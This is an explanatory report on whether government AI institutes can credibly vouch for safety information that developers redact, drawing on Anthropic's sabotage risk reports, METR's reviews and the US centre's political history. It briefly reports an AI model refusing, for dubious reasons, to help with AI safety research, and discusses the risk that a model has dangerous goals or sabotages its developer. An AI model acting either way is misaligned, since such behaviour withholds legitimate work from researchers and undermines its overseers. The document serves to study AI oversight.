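# Political Independence and Credibility of Government AI Institutes as Attesters of Withheld Developer Information

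## What does it mean for a government institute to vouch for information a developer withholds?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety reports that explain what a model can do, how it might cause serious harm and why they think the risk is acceptable. Developers often black out passages or omit material from the public versions. Any of this material that bears on safety is *withheld information*. An outsider who has seen it can tell the public whether it supports the company's claims. That statement is an *attestation*, and the person or body that makes it is an *attester*.

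Governments already run institutes that test AI models and deal with developers in confidence. The three that matter most here are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and the European Commission's AI Office. They are natural candidates to vouch for information that developers withhold, but they sit inside ministries and executives whose leaders have their own interests in how the AI industry looks, so their credibility depends on more than technical skill.

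### One redacted footnote

Early in 2026 the American developer Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. The report rates the risk that the model's own actions contribute to a catastrophe as "very low but not negligible". Part of Anthropic's argument is that the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, had been widely used without any sign that it was pursuing dangerous goals, and that the new model resembles it and so probably has no such goals either. In an appendix Anthropic concedes that the two models differ moderately in several ways, but asserts that the differences are small enough to rule out dramatic changes in capability or style of reasoning. In a one-sentence footnote that follows, Anthropic discloses that it has removed some content to protect its intellectual property.

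The missing text presumably describes the differences. Without it, readers cannot check Anthropic's claim that they are small. That claim matters because Anthropic writes that the argument depends crucially on the earlier model having had similar training.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, gives four main reasons for withholding information. Export controls, national security restrictions or contracts with third parties may legally prevent disclosure. The information may contain trade secrets, especially about how the company trains its models. It may be hazardous, because a precise account of a safeguard helps people get around it. Or it may expose private facts about individuals. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) also left out preliminary analyses that the company was still refining.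 This reason is looser than the others and could cover a lot of material.

The gaps vary in size. The contents list of Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) shows one whole appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]". Anthropic cut an entire incident from the next risk report, in August 2026. It had asked one of its own Claude models to check the draft against internal records. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the model's review ranked that incident among the most informative about whether Anthropic's models behave as intended, and added that Anthropic could have printed an abstracted version. A Claude model is not independent of Anthropic, but without its review the public would not know that the cut was important.

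All four of the policy's reasons for withholding information are respectable, but any of them could also be used to hide something embarrassing, and the reader of a footnote cannot tell whether that has happened. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, came away from the August document moderately reassured, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An attester could replace that presumption with evidence. Without revealing the hidden text, it could tell the public whether the text matches its label, whether it supports the claim beside it, and whether a careful reader who saw it would change their mind.

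### The parts of an attestation

The closest thing to an attestation so far came from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted sabotage report, and METR published its assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, in March 2026. The review is a useful example because it has every part an attestation needs: a claim, the material seen, the check made, a finding, and the right to publish that finding.

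A claim that a government institute vouches for has to be specific enough to be shown false. For example, an institute could vouch that Opus 4.6 is similar enough to Opus 4.5 for experience with the older model to count as evidence. It could not vouch that "the model is safe", because no withheld document could settle that. METR split Anthropic's case into fifteen claims and graded each one.

An attester can honestly vouch only for claims supported by the material it has seen. METR read the five passages missing from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and it got answers to more than two dozen questions. Much of this was Anthropic's own account of its evidence. If a developer withholds unfavorable evidence from the attester as well as the public, the attestation will be wrong even if the attester is sincere.

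Reading a company's summary of an experiment is a weaker check than reading the logs, and repeating the experiment is stronger than either. METR's check consisted of reading, asking questions and comparing the answers with its own measurements of the model.

The finding then has to connect the withheld material to the claim. METR was mostly satisfied with the redactions themselves. It thought that disclosure would do Anthropic some harm in all five cases without much improving public understanding of the risk, though the company could have released part of one passage with little harm. It also corrected the label on one cut, which was marked as intellectual property but contained only commercially sensitive information.

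METR was less comfortable with the continuity premise. Based on Anthropic's private description of the changes in scale and training, and on its own measurements, METR thought the changes were plausibly large enough that Opus 4.5's good behaviour gives no strong assurance about Opus 4.6. It classed this as a minor issue and still agreed with the wider claim that the model was unlikely to have dangerous goals. Even so, readers of Anthropic's footnote can learn from METR's assessment that the premise is weaker than it looked, without learning any trade secrets.

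METR attributed its doubt to the correspondence and wrote that the redacted passages had little influence on its conclusions overall. The withheld information that mattered most was therefore material the report had never contained, and METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. An attester who checks only the marked redactions may miss more important omissions.

The clearest example is METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which contains both a negative and a positive attestation in the strict sense. Anthropic had surveyed 16 of its staff on whether Opus 4.6 could soon stand in for an entry-level researcher, and had told the public that none of them believed it met the threshold. METR learned from correspondence that one of the 16 had never directly answered the question. It called the public statement inaccurate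 and expected Anthropic to correct it. On other points, METR found Anthropic's public summaries generally consistent with what it had seen in private.

In the same review, METR agreed that the risk in question was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate to show this, and relied instead on its own tests and months of public use. An attester can therefore agree with a developer's conclusion without finding that the withheld evidence supports it. If the attester reports only that it agrees, the public learns little about what the developer is withholding.

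The last issue is the right to publish. Anthropic could veto publication of the automated R&D review entirely. METR attributed this arrangement to the pilot stage of the process and wants to end it. Anthropic did not use the veto and redacted nothing. It had also let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so people could at least have noticed if the review never appeared. Under the policy in force since July 2026, outside reviewers must protect confidential details but may otherwise publish what they like. However, the policy requires Anthropic to commission an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its governing bodies, asks for one, or if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that can automate AI research. The company's own officers and governing bodies decide whether a report meets that description. A review requested by the Trust may stay private.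 The Trust did not request a review of the August report.

### Testing, advice and approval

Most of what government institutes do with developers is not attestation, and it is easy to credit them with attestations they have not made.

*Pre-deployment testing* means that an outside body examines a model before the developer releases it. In attestation, the outside body examines what the developer knows and has not published. The joint work of 2025, in which developers and the US and UK institutes probed the safeguards on several models, was testing. So was AISI's work before the release of Claude Opus 4.5, which found that the model sometimes refused, for dubious reasons, to help with AI safety research. Anthropic had missed the problem, and it disclosed AISI's finding in its own documents. For Opus 4.6, the company reported that such refusals had become much rarer. METR at first objected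 that nobody had explained the change, then withdrew the objection after Anthropic explained the cause in private. This was only a small step towards attestation, because the public knows that an explanation exists and that it satisfied METR, but not what the explanation was.

Advice to ministers may draw on the same withheld information and may be franker than anything an institute would publish, but it gives the public no assurance because the public does not see it. Approval of a release is a decision with consequences, and a body can approve a model without explaining what it saw. The founding paper of the UK AI Safety Institute, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), stated that the institute would not designate any system as safe and would hold no responsibility for release decisions.

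AISI, CAISSI and the AI Office do not appear to have published any statement comparable to METR's reviews. The British institute's founding paper does, however, say that outsiders cannot verify the results of developers' internal evaluations, and it suggests that the institute could act as a "trusted intermediary" that passes on information responsibly. Anthropic's policy lets the company withhold text from outside reviewers where the law forbids sharing it. A state institute with security clearances would have an advantage over a nonprofit like METR here, because it could lawfully read some of that text.

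### Three institutes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes itself on its website as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is part of a ministry and has no separate legal existence. The government founded it in November 2023 through a policy paper rather than a statute, and called it the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The founding paper describes it as "not a regulator", and developers give it access voluntarily. The OECD's database entry, *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), classes it as an advisory body and names Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies whose models it evaluates.

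CAISSI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025, when the US Department of Commerce said it would stay within NIST. It took its present name after a September 2026 order in which President Trump replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch (US Department of Commerce, 2026). Executive decisions like these created the centre and shaped it. According to the mission page for NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its access depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and its evaluations are unclassified. The page also describes the centre as industry's primary point of contact in the government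 and gives it the task of guarding American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, which is a reason for it to want American models to look good.

The European Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 inside one of its own departments. The office supervises general-purpose AI models under the EU AI Act, which binds developers who offer such models in the Union, wherever they are based. It is the only one of the three with compulsory access, because the Act lets the Commission demand documents, evaluate a model and fine a company that refuses. But the office is not an independent agency, and its decisions are the Commission's.

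### Independent of whom?

People who call an evaluator independent usually mean independent of the developer. The British institute's founding paper promised evaluations "independent of commercial pressures". Anthropic's policy is that reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff, and that teams whose revenue depends entirely on Anthropic and similar firms are ineligible. None of these conditions concerns ties to a government.

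Taxpayers fund a public institute, so it doesn't depend on developers for money. It does depend on them for access if they can withdraw their cooperation. Private evaluators share this weakness, and the Associated Press pointed out in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) that the big companies can limit or end these evaluators' access.

Independence from politicians is separate from independence from developers. Some governments treat a domestic company's success as a national goal, and a minister may want such a *national champion* to look safe, while a president may want a company that has opposed him to look reckless. An institute that takes no money from any developer could still give in to either of them. A developer can also influence the institute through the minister, which rules about shareholdings and family ties will not cover.

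The law can provide some of this protection, which is called *formal independence*. But the protection ultimately depends on *actual independence*, which is how far a body decides and publishes in practice without political interference. Six criteria help to judge both.

1. Appointment and removal. Who chooses the head, for how long, and on what grounds can anyone dismiss them? A head who serves at a minister's pleasure needs no order to know which finding would cost them the job. In April 2026 CAISSI's new director lost the post within days of getting it.

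2. Direction in individual cases. Ministers may reasonably set general priorities, such as more work on cyberattacks. It is a different thing to tell an institute what to conclude about one company's model, or not to look at it.

3. Budget. Who sets it, and how quickly can they cut it? Size matters as well as security. CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget according to the Associated Press, and a body that small will depend heavily on developers to explain their own documents.

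4. Power to compel access. This looks like a point about developers only. But an institute that has a legal right to the documents does not need a minister's goodwill to get them, and a minister cannot bargain its access away so easily.

5. Publication control, the power to decide whether, when and in what words a finding appears. For attestation this is the criterion closest to the bone. An institute may be free to find whatever it likes, but if someone else can hold back the bad news, the public will hear only the good.

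6. Outside scrutiny. Can a legislature, a court, an auditor or a second reviewer with clearance look at what the institute saw and what it did with it? The public cannot inspect the withheld information, so it would have trouble noticing a doctored attestation. Somebody outside the chain of command has to be able to.

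## Why does political independence affect what an attestation is worth?

When METR reported that one of the 16 staff in Anthropic's survey had never directly answered the question, nobody outside the two organisations could check the claim. Readers who believed METR did so largely because it had no obvious reason to make the claim up. It also had some reason to keep quiet, since it needs Anthropic's cooperation to see anything.

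Readers of an attestation cannot see the evidence, so they have only the statement and whatever they know about the body that made it. They have to judge how likely that body would have been to make the same statement if the material had not supported the developer. If the body was equally likely to make the statement either way, it is worth nothing as evidence, even if it happens to be true.

If politicians can dismiss an institute's director over an awkward finding, the institute may endorse weak cases that a more secure director would reject. This possibility makes an attestation worth less to readers, even without proof that it happened, because the published statement would look the same either way.

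### A worked example

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how much political independence matters. The inputs below are invented, so only the reasoning applies to real institutes.

Suppose that a reader begins with an 80% belief that the withheld material supports the developer's claim. Call such a case sound, and the other 20% unsound. A neutral attester reads the material and endorses 95% of sound cases. It makes mistakes, so it also endorses 10% of unsound ones. After an endorsement, the chance that the case is sound is

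(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) = 0.76 / 0.78 ≈ 97%.

In a thousand such cases, 800 would be sound and 200 unsound. The neutral attester would endorse 780 of the thousand, 760 of them correctly.

An attester can lean towards endorsing without being corrupt. It may give the developer the benefit of every doubt because its minister likes good news. If it endorses 99% of sound cases and 60% of unsound ones, it will make 912 endorsements in a thousand cases, and 120 of them will be wrong. Its endorsement then raises the reader's confidence that a case is sound from 80% to only 87%.

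Almost all of the damage comes from the unsound cases. The leaning attester treats honest developers slightly better than the neutral one does, so they will have no reason to complain, and a long record of correct endorsements would not reveal its lean.

The leaning attester's adverse findings, however, are stronger evidence than the neutral attester's. A finding against the developer raises the chance that the case is unsound from 20% to 82% if it comes from the neutral attester, and to 91% if it comes from the leaning attester, because the leaning attester rarely rejects a sound case. The table adds two more invented attesters, one that leans against the developer and one that is honest but sees too little of the material to catch more than half of the unsound cases.

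| Attester | Endorses sound cases | Endorses unsound cases | Chance sound after endorsement | Chance unsound after adverse finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 95% | 10% | 97% | 82% |
| Leans towards the developer | 99% | 60% | 87% | 91% |
| Leans against the developer | 40% | 1% | 99% | 29% |
| Honest but poorly informed | 95% | 50% | 88% | 71% |

### When a biased adviser is useful

The 91% is an instance of an older result. In 1985 the political scientist Calvert showed that a rational decision maker should prefer biased advice in some reasonable circumstances, even if it is no easier to get than neutral advice. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the idea to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to danger in a way that a neutral adviser's recommendation cannot.

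Which attester is more useful depends on the decision. Suppose a legislator would demand a halt to a release only if the chance of unsoundness passed 85%. An adverse finding from the neutral attester raises that chance to only 82%, but one from the leaning attester raises it past the threshold. A hospital that will adopt a model only if the chance of soundness passes 90% can act on the neutral attester's endorsement but not the leaning attester's.

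People usually want an attestation for the same reason as the hospital, to decide whether they can stop worrying about a redaction. A bias towards endorsement spoils an attestation for that purpose. The leaning attester also flags problems much less often, catching 80 of the 200 unsound cases, while the neutral attester catches 180.

Calvert's point also depends on the reader knowing which way the adviser leans. A politically directed institute's lean may depend on whether the government sees the company as a national champion or an opponent. If a reader thinks the institute is equally likely to lean either way, at the rates in the table, an adverse finding raises the reader's estimate from 20% to only 36%. Bad news from a friendly source loses most of its extra value when the reader can't tell whether the source is friendly.

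An attester also chooses its words. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models an informed sender advising a receiver with different interests. The receiver knows the sender can say anything. In equilibrium, the sender in effect reports only which of several ranges the truth falls in.

Suppose the withheld material implies a risk between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The public wants an accurate estimate. The institute wants the public's estimate to be 0.1 too low, and dislikes missing that target equally in either direction. It cannot credibly report a risk of 0.62, because readers would expect it to have lowered the figure and would correct for that, which would tempt it to lower the figure further. At most, it can credibly report that the risk is "low", meaning up to 0.7, or "high", meaning above 0.7. The cutoff is 0.7 because at that risk the institute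 wants the public to believe 0.6, which is midway between the 0.35 that readers would infer from "low" and the 0.85 they would infer from "high", so it has no reason to prefer either word. If the bias grows from 0.1 to 0.25, "low" covers the whole range and the public learns nothing from the report.

Crawford and Sobel also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are more similar. An institute that answers to a minister may therefore be able to convey little more than "no serious concerns", even if its staff know much more.

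### Silence

The simplest way to slant a message is to withhold it, and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) works out what an audience should infer when someone does. A salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can report or conceal each one, but he cannot misreport. He would show excellent data, so a buyer who sees nothing rules that out. A salesman with merely good data then has reason to show it too, or the buyer will assume it is worse. The same reasoning applies to successively worse data, until the buyer treats anything concealed as very unfavourable, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

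Milgrom's result does not apply to safety reports. If it did, readers would take every redaction as a confession, developers would stop redacting, and nobody would need an attester. The result assumes that disclosure does no harm and that the buyer can detect concealment. Redactions fail the first condition, because publishing a trade secret or a hazardous detail does harm, so even a developer with nothing embarrassing to hide has reason to redact. Unmarked omissions fail the second, because readers cannot see that anything is missing. Milgrom mentioned the case of a buyer who cannot tell how much the salesman knows, but did not explore it.

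That unexplored case is close to the position of someone waiting for a government institute to publish a finding. If the neutral attester from the earlier example reviews only half of all cases without announcing which, and a minister suppresses 70% of its adverse findings but no endorsements, 577 out of a thousand cases end in silence. The attester never reviewed 500 of those, of which 100 are unsound. The minister suppressed the findings in the other 77, of which 63 are unsound. After silence, the chance that a case is unsound is therefore 163 in 577, or 28%, compared with the 20% the reader started with. Most silence comes from cases that were never reviewed, so it is only weak evidence of a suppressed finding. Silence from the US centre is uninformative in much the same way because its reviews are secret.

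Suppression also makes the published record look better than the full record. The attester endorsed 390 of the 500 cases it reviewed, or 78%, but endorsements made up 92% of the 423 findings that reached the public. Each endorsement is still worth as much as before, because the minister did not interfere with those. Suppression misleads readers who take the absence of bad news as good news, and anyone who judges the industry by the published findings.

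The result changes sharply if the attester announces each review when it begins. In this simple model, silence after an announcement can only mean that an adverse finding was suppressed. The chance of unsoundness is then 82%, the same as if the attester had published the finding, so the minister gains nothing by suppressing it. Real reviews also stall for ordinary reasons, so the true figure would be lower. Even so, by letting METR tell people that a review was under way, Anthropic made any later silence some evidence of an adverse finding.

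In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. An institute that reduces a long confidential review to a page has similar freedom to choose what to include. A wary reader will assume that anything left out is no more reassuring than the least reassuring sentence on the page.

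### Why a minister's promise is not enough

A minister can easily promise never to interfere, but will have a strong incentive to break that promise when a bad finding arrives.

The political scientist Giandomenico Majone (1998) argues in *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* that governments now set up independent regulators mainly to make their policies credible. An elected majority cannot bind the next one, so anyone relying on its policy has to allow for a reversal. The usual explanation for independent regulators is that politicians lack expertise, but Majone points out that politicians write very detailed tax policy and hire experts when they need them.

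Public utilities are his clearest case. Once a company has sunk its money into pipes or power lines, it cannot move them, and politicians are tempted to win votes by holding prices below cost. Investors foresee this and hold back. A government that gives up control of prices can attract investment that promises could not. The same reasoning applies to attestation, where the government needs readers' belief rather than investors' money. If a minister can suppress bad news, readers will discount good news even when it is true.

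Majone described a related problem between countries. If several governments agree to fine industrial polluters heavily, but each national regulator alone decides how strictly to enforce the rules, each regulator will be tempted to go easier on domestic firms. The other governments will find it hard to know whether it has. An institute that reviews a domestic company's confidential files has even more discretion, and foreign readers can see even less of how the institute uses it.

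According to Gilardi (2007), in *Same, But Different*, delegation solves this only if the agent is not prone to the same reversals as the politician and the politician has no opportunity to influence the agent's decisions. This conflicts with politicians' normal instinct to appoint people who share their goals. A minister who puts a loyal ally in charge of an institute will make it less credible, although it may serve the minister better.

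Gehring (2004) noted that oversight can work without explicit action, because an agent may anticipate sanctions and adapt to what the principal expects. He contrasted such an agent with a fiduciary, which uses its own discretion in the principal's interest without immediate oversight. An institute could go for years without receiving an improper instruction and still be an agent rather than a fiduciary.

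This matters more for bodies whose only power is to inform. In *The New European Agencies*, Majone (1997) looked at European agencies that mostly lacked regulatory powers and could do little more than provide information and network with other institutions. He argued that information changes behaviour only if people believe it, and that belief depends on reputation. An attester that the public distrusts cannot fall back on fines, as a regulator can. Majone hoped that membership of an international network would help, because an agency that gave in to political pressure would lose standing with its foreign partners and find later cooperation harder.

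The theory does not describe everything that legislators do. Franchino (2002) examined 601 provisions of European legislation and found, surprisingly, that legal constraints were associated more with delegation for credibility than with delegation for efficiency. Lawmakers may therefore restrict the same bodies whose credibility is supposed to depend on their freedom. Formal independence also does not always bring actual independence, as *The independence of regulatory authorities* shows for European regulators.

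### The auditors of Gujarat

All of this assumes that people who report on others slant their reports to suit whoever has power over them. The best direct test is a two-year field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran with the state's environmental regulator and reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

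Gujarat required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below what the measurements should have cost in most plants, so some auditors were evidently not taking all of the readings. This happened even though auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for false reports.

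The researchers studied all 473 plants that qualified for the audit in two industrial regions, and randomly put about half of them under new rules. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat measurements, and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

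Under the old rules, the audits were very unreliable. For particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but 59% exceeded it in the repeat measurements. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

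The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more pollution where the new rules applied. This matters for anyone who would base an institute's credibility on its staff's integrity, because only the firms' incentives had changed. The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because the dirtiest plants cleaned up.

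The figures also allow a rough check on the invented attesters in the worked example. If auditors never reported a clean reading as a breach, they passed about 65% of the readings they should have failed under the old rules and about 14% under the new ones. Those rates are fairly close to the example's 60% and 10%, although the auditors' bias came from being paid by a client.

Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment cannot separate the effect of random assignment from that of central pay or repeat measurements, because they introduced the new rules as a package. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that this pay helped by itself, but that comparison was not randomised. Over a longer period, the people who repeated the measurements might have started to collude with the auditors. Misreporting also continued under the new rules, with 39% of the auditors'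 particulate readings in the band just under the limit, compared with 14% of the repeat readings.

The Gujarat experiment has a larger gap when applied to government institutes, because it changed who chose and paid the auditor but not political control. The same state regulator received the reports in both groups, and the researchers did not vary whether any official wanted a plant to look clean. Developers do not pay the British institute or the US centre, so both already have part of the independence that the new rules gave the auditors. The experiment therefore supports trusting a public institute over an evaluator that the developer hires. One could reasonably infer from the mechanism that a minister distorts findings as much as a paying client does, but the experiment did not test this.

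The repeat measurements are also harder to copy when the evidence is a developer's confidential files. A second team could return to the same chimney and take another reading, but an equivalent check of the files needs a second reader with the same access, because the public cannot see them.

### A government's own interest in the truth

A serious argument against this suspicion is that elected governments have their own reasons to want honest evaluations. If a model that a government's institute endorsed helps someone shut down a hospital network, voters will know to blame the government. Governments also buy AI systems, and their security services need to know what those systems can do. On this view, a private evaluator has less at stake than a minister does.

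The argument is strong for advice that the minister reads in private. It is much weaker for public statements, because a government can want to know the truth without wanting everyone else to know it. Similarly, the salesman in Milgrom's model knows the quality of his product but wants to sell it. A government could quietly fix a danger while its institute told the public that the danger had never existed.

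Majone observed that politicians facing regular elections have few incentives to pursue policies that will succeed only after the next one. A reassuring statement about a domestic company benefits them immediately, while a disaster that discredits it may not happen until a successor is in office. Political bias may distort even private advice. According to the model in *The Politics of Biased Information* (2009), the information that reaches a sufficiently biased policymaker takes on the policymaker's bias. A minister who has made it clear that a company must succeed may therefore never receive an honest assessment of it.

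Independence does not compensate for a lack of knowledge, which gives the case for government some support. In the table, an endorsement from an honest attester that sees too little is worth 88%, barely more than the 87% for a well-informed but biased one. If a government institute can read classified material that a nonprofit cannot, that access might make up for a good deal of political pressure. Independence also has a democratic drawback, because voters cannot remove the people who run an independent body. Majone took this objection seriously and proposed holding such bodies more firmly to account without making them less independent.

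Even if a government sincerely wants the truth published, readers cannot observe its sincerity. Suppose a reader thinks the institute is as likely as not to lean towards the developer. An endorsement raises this reader's confidence in the developer's claim from 80% to 92%, even if the institute is in fact neutral and its endorsement would justify 97%. Another assurance of good intentions will not reduce the reader's doubt, but the government might reduce it by giving up its power to interfere with the institute.

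## Who directs the US centre, and what has changed since 2025?

The US government can still interfere with its AI institute, CAISSI, and has done so repeatedly since 2025. The centre has been part of NIST since the Biden administration, and formally answers to NIST's director, who answers to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who answers to President Trump. But the White House has pushed out a director, changed the words the centre uses and given similar work to the National Security Agency (NSA). According to unnamed officials, it has also begun to supervise some of the centre's staff directly.

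### From safety to standards

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. According to the EA Crux Project's unsigned wiki article *US AI Safety Institute*, the institute had no regulatory powers, but it signed formal agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the British. The Associated Press quotes the stated aim of this cooperation as the "safe, secure, and transparent development" of AI models.

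The first reported change under Trump was to the agreement that the institute's research partners sign. Wired reported in March 2025 that NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills partners should bring, and had asked them to prioritise "reducing ideological bias". The agreement covered joint research, not tests of a particular company's model, so it is weak evidence of how the institute would have judged a developer's claims. But it does show that the institute's paperwork reflected a new president's priorities within about two months of his taking office.

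In late May 2025, two unnamed sources told Axios that the administration planned to rename the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Safety and Leadership. One of them had seen an early draft of the announcement, which gave the institute largely the same responsibilities as before (*AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership*, 2025). In June, Lutnick instead announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name.

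In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". The new centre would be "industry's primary point of contact" in the government and would focus its evaluations on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess American and foreign systems and the state of international competition.

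Some observers saw little change in this. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a post by Chris MacKenzie for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The centre stayed in NIST and kept its voluntary agreements and testing work. A few days earlier, Lutnick had described something close to attestation. He told an awards ceremony that companies want a place to go where someone can answer the questions "Has someone checked out this model? Is this a safe model?" He added that the government would not regulate, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*.

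But the narrower list of risks matters for attestation. The redacted footnote in Anthropic's sabotage report concerned whether a model might have dangerous goals of its own. That is not a cyber, biological or chemical weapons risk, and it is hard to call "demonstrable" before something goes wrong. The words "such as" in the mission statement still allow the centre to study this risk, but a director who did so would have less support from the statement than before.

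The White House gave the centre more specific work in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025. The plan put CAISI in charge of evaluating frontier models for national security risks in partnership with their developers, and gave it the job of assessing adversaries' AI systems, including Chinese models. At that point the centre was the administration's main evaluator of advanced AI.

### The president's vocabulary

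The 2026 renaming barely changed the centre's mission. NIST's current page for the centre repeats the six tasks from Lutnick's 2025 statement nearly word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI" (for example, "the security of SI systems"). The only other notable difference is that the page refers to "NIST staff" where the statement named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory.

The substitution comes from Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on September 29, 2026. The order, as printed in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, tells agencies to use the new term in public communications, websites, reports and policy documents, citing "the limitless opportunities" that the technology creates for Americans. NIST last edited its general page on the technology, now titled *Super intelligence* (2017), the day after the order.

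The order does not change the centre's legal position. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* notes that the new term covers the same technologies as the existing statutory definition of AI. Mondaq's legal commentary *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* agrees that the order changes terminology and not the scope of the law. An agency can follow a style rule and still report honestly, but the president chose a promotional term for a technology that the centre is supposed to assess neutrally, and the centre has to use it in its findings.

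### Two directors and an acting head

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became the centre's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. Anthropic was then in a dispute with the administration. The Pentagon had effectively blacklisted the company in February, after it refused to loosen safeguards on autonomous weapons and surveillance, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*.

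Several outlets agree that the administration forced Burns out, but the evidence for its motive comes from unnamed officials. The White House abruptly asked him to resign, and some officials felt that the feud with Anthropic was the reason, according to Wall Street Journal reporting carried in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The Washington Post reported that the White House acted after realising that Burns had worked for Anthropic, according to Financial Express' *Who is Chris Fall?*.

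Caution about such an appointment is defensible, because a former employee might go easy on old colleagues, and readers of an attestation about Anthropic would want to know about the connection. The usual remedy is for the director to stay out of decisions about the former employer. Removing Burns from the job went much further, and it showed other candidates that a past employer's quarrel with the president could end their appointment. That risk matters because many of the people best able to read a developer's confidential files have worked for a developer.

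His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. The Commerce Department praised his "scientific leadership". Fall resigned in July after about three months, and the administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The centre still had no permanent leader when the Associated Press reported on it in November.

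Fall's short tenure also shows how the centre's work can overlap with the government's dealings with a company. SAN reported that in June the Commerce Department made Anthropic block foreign users from its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The restrictions lasted nearly three weeks. According to Financial Express, Politico reported at the time that Fall was behind the talks with senior Anthropic executives about restoring access. Fall would therefore have overseen any attestation about Anthropic while also negotiating with it for the department that had restricted its products, which gives a company reason to be careful about what it shows him.

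### The June executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had called off signing an earlier version because he did not want the government to slow innovation, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as the latest in a series on AI and cybersecurity.

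Under the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the development of classified tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also set a threshold, and the NSA's director decides which models pass it and become "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The order bars reading these provisions as creating a compulsory licence for new models.

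The order never mentions CAISI. The lead agencies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, when they design the process, but the NSA's director need not consult Commerce before deciding that a model is covered. The president gave the main decisions about cyber capabilities to others less than a year after the Action Plan put the centre in the lead on national security evaluations.

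Unnamed sources in the Hindustan Times text said some officials thought the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The Wall Street Journal itself described the order as a win for the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, who wanted the government to give security more weight when it evaluates models. A national security memo from the same week discussed AI threats without including the centre. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities. The centre was again absent, though the Commerce Department took part.

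The centre still has some role. In October, Reuters described it as playing a part in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. But even a full part in this process would not make it an attester. The order offers the government access to models, not to the internal documents behind a developer's safety report. It covers cyber capabilities, but developers also withhold material about biological risks, training methods and a model's possible goals. It allows officials to share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but has no provision for telling the public.

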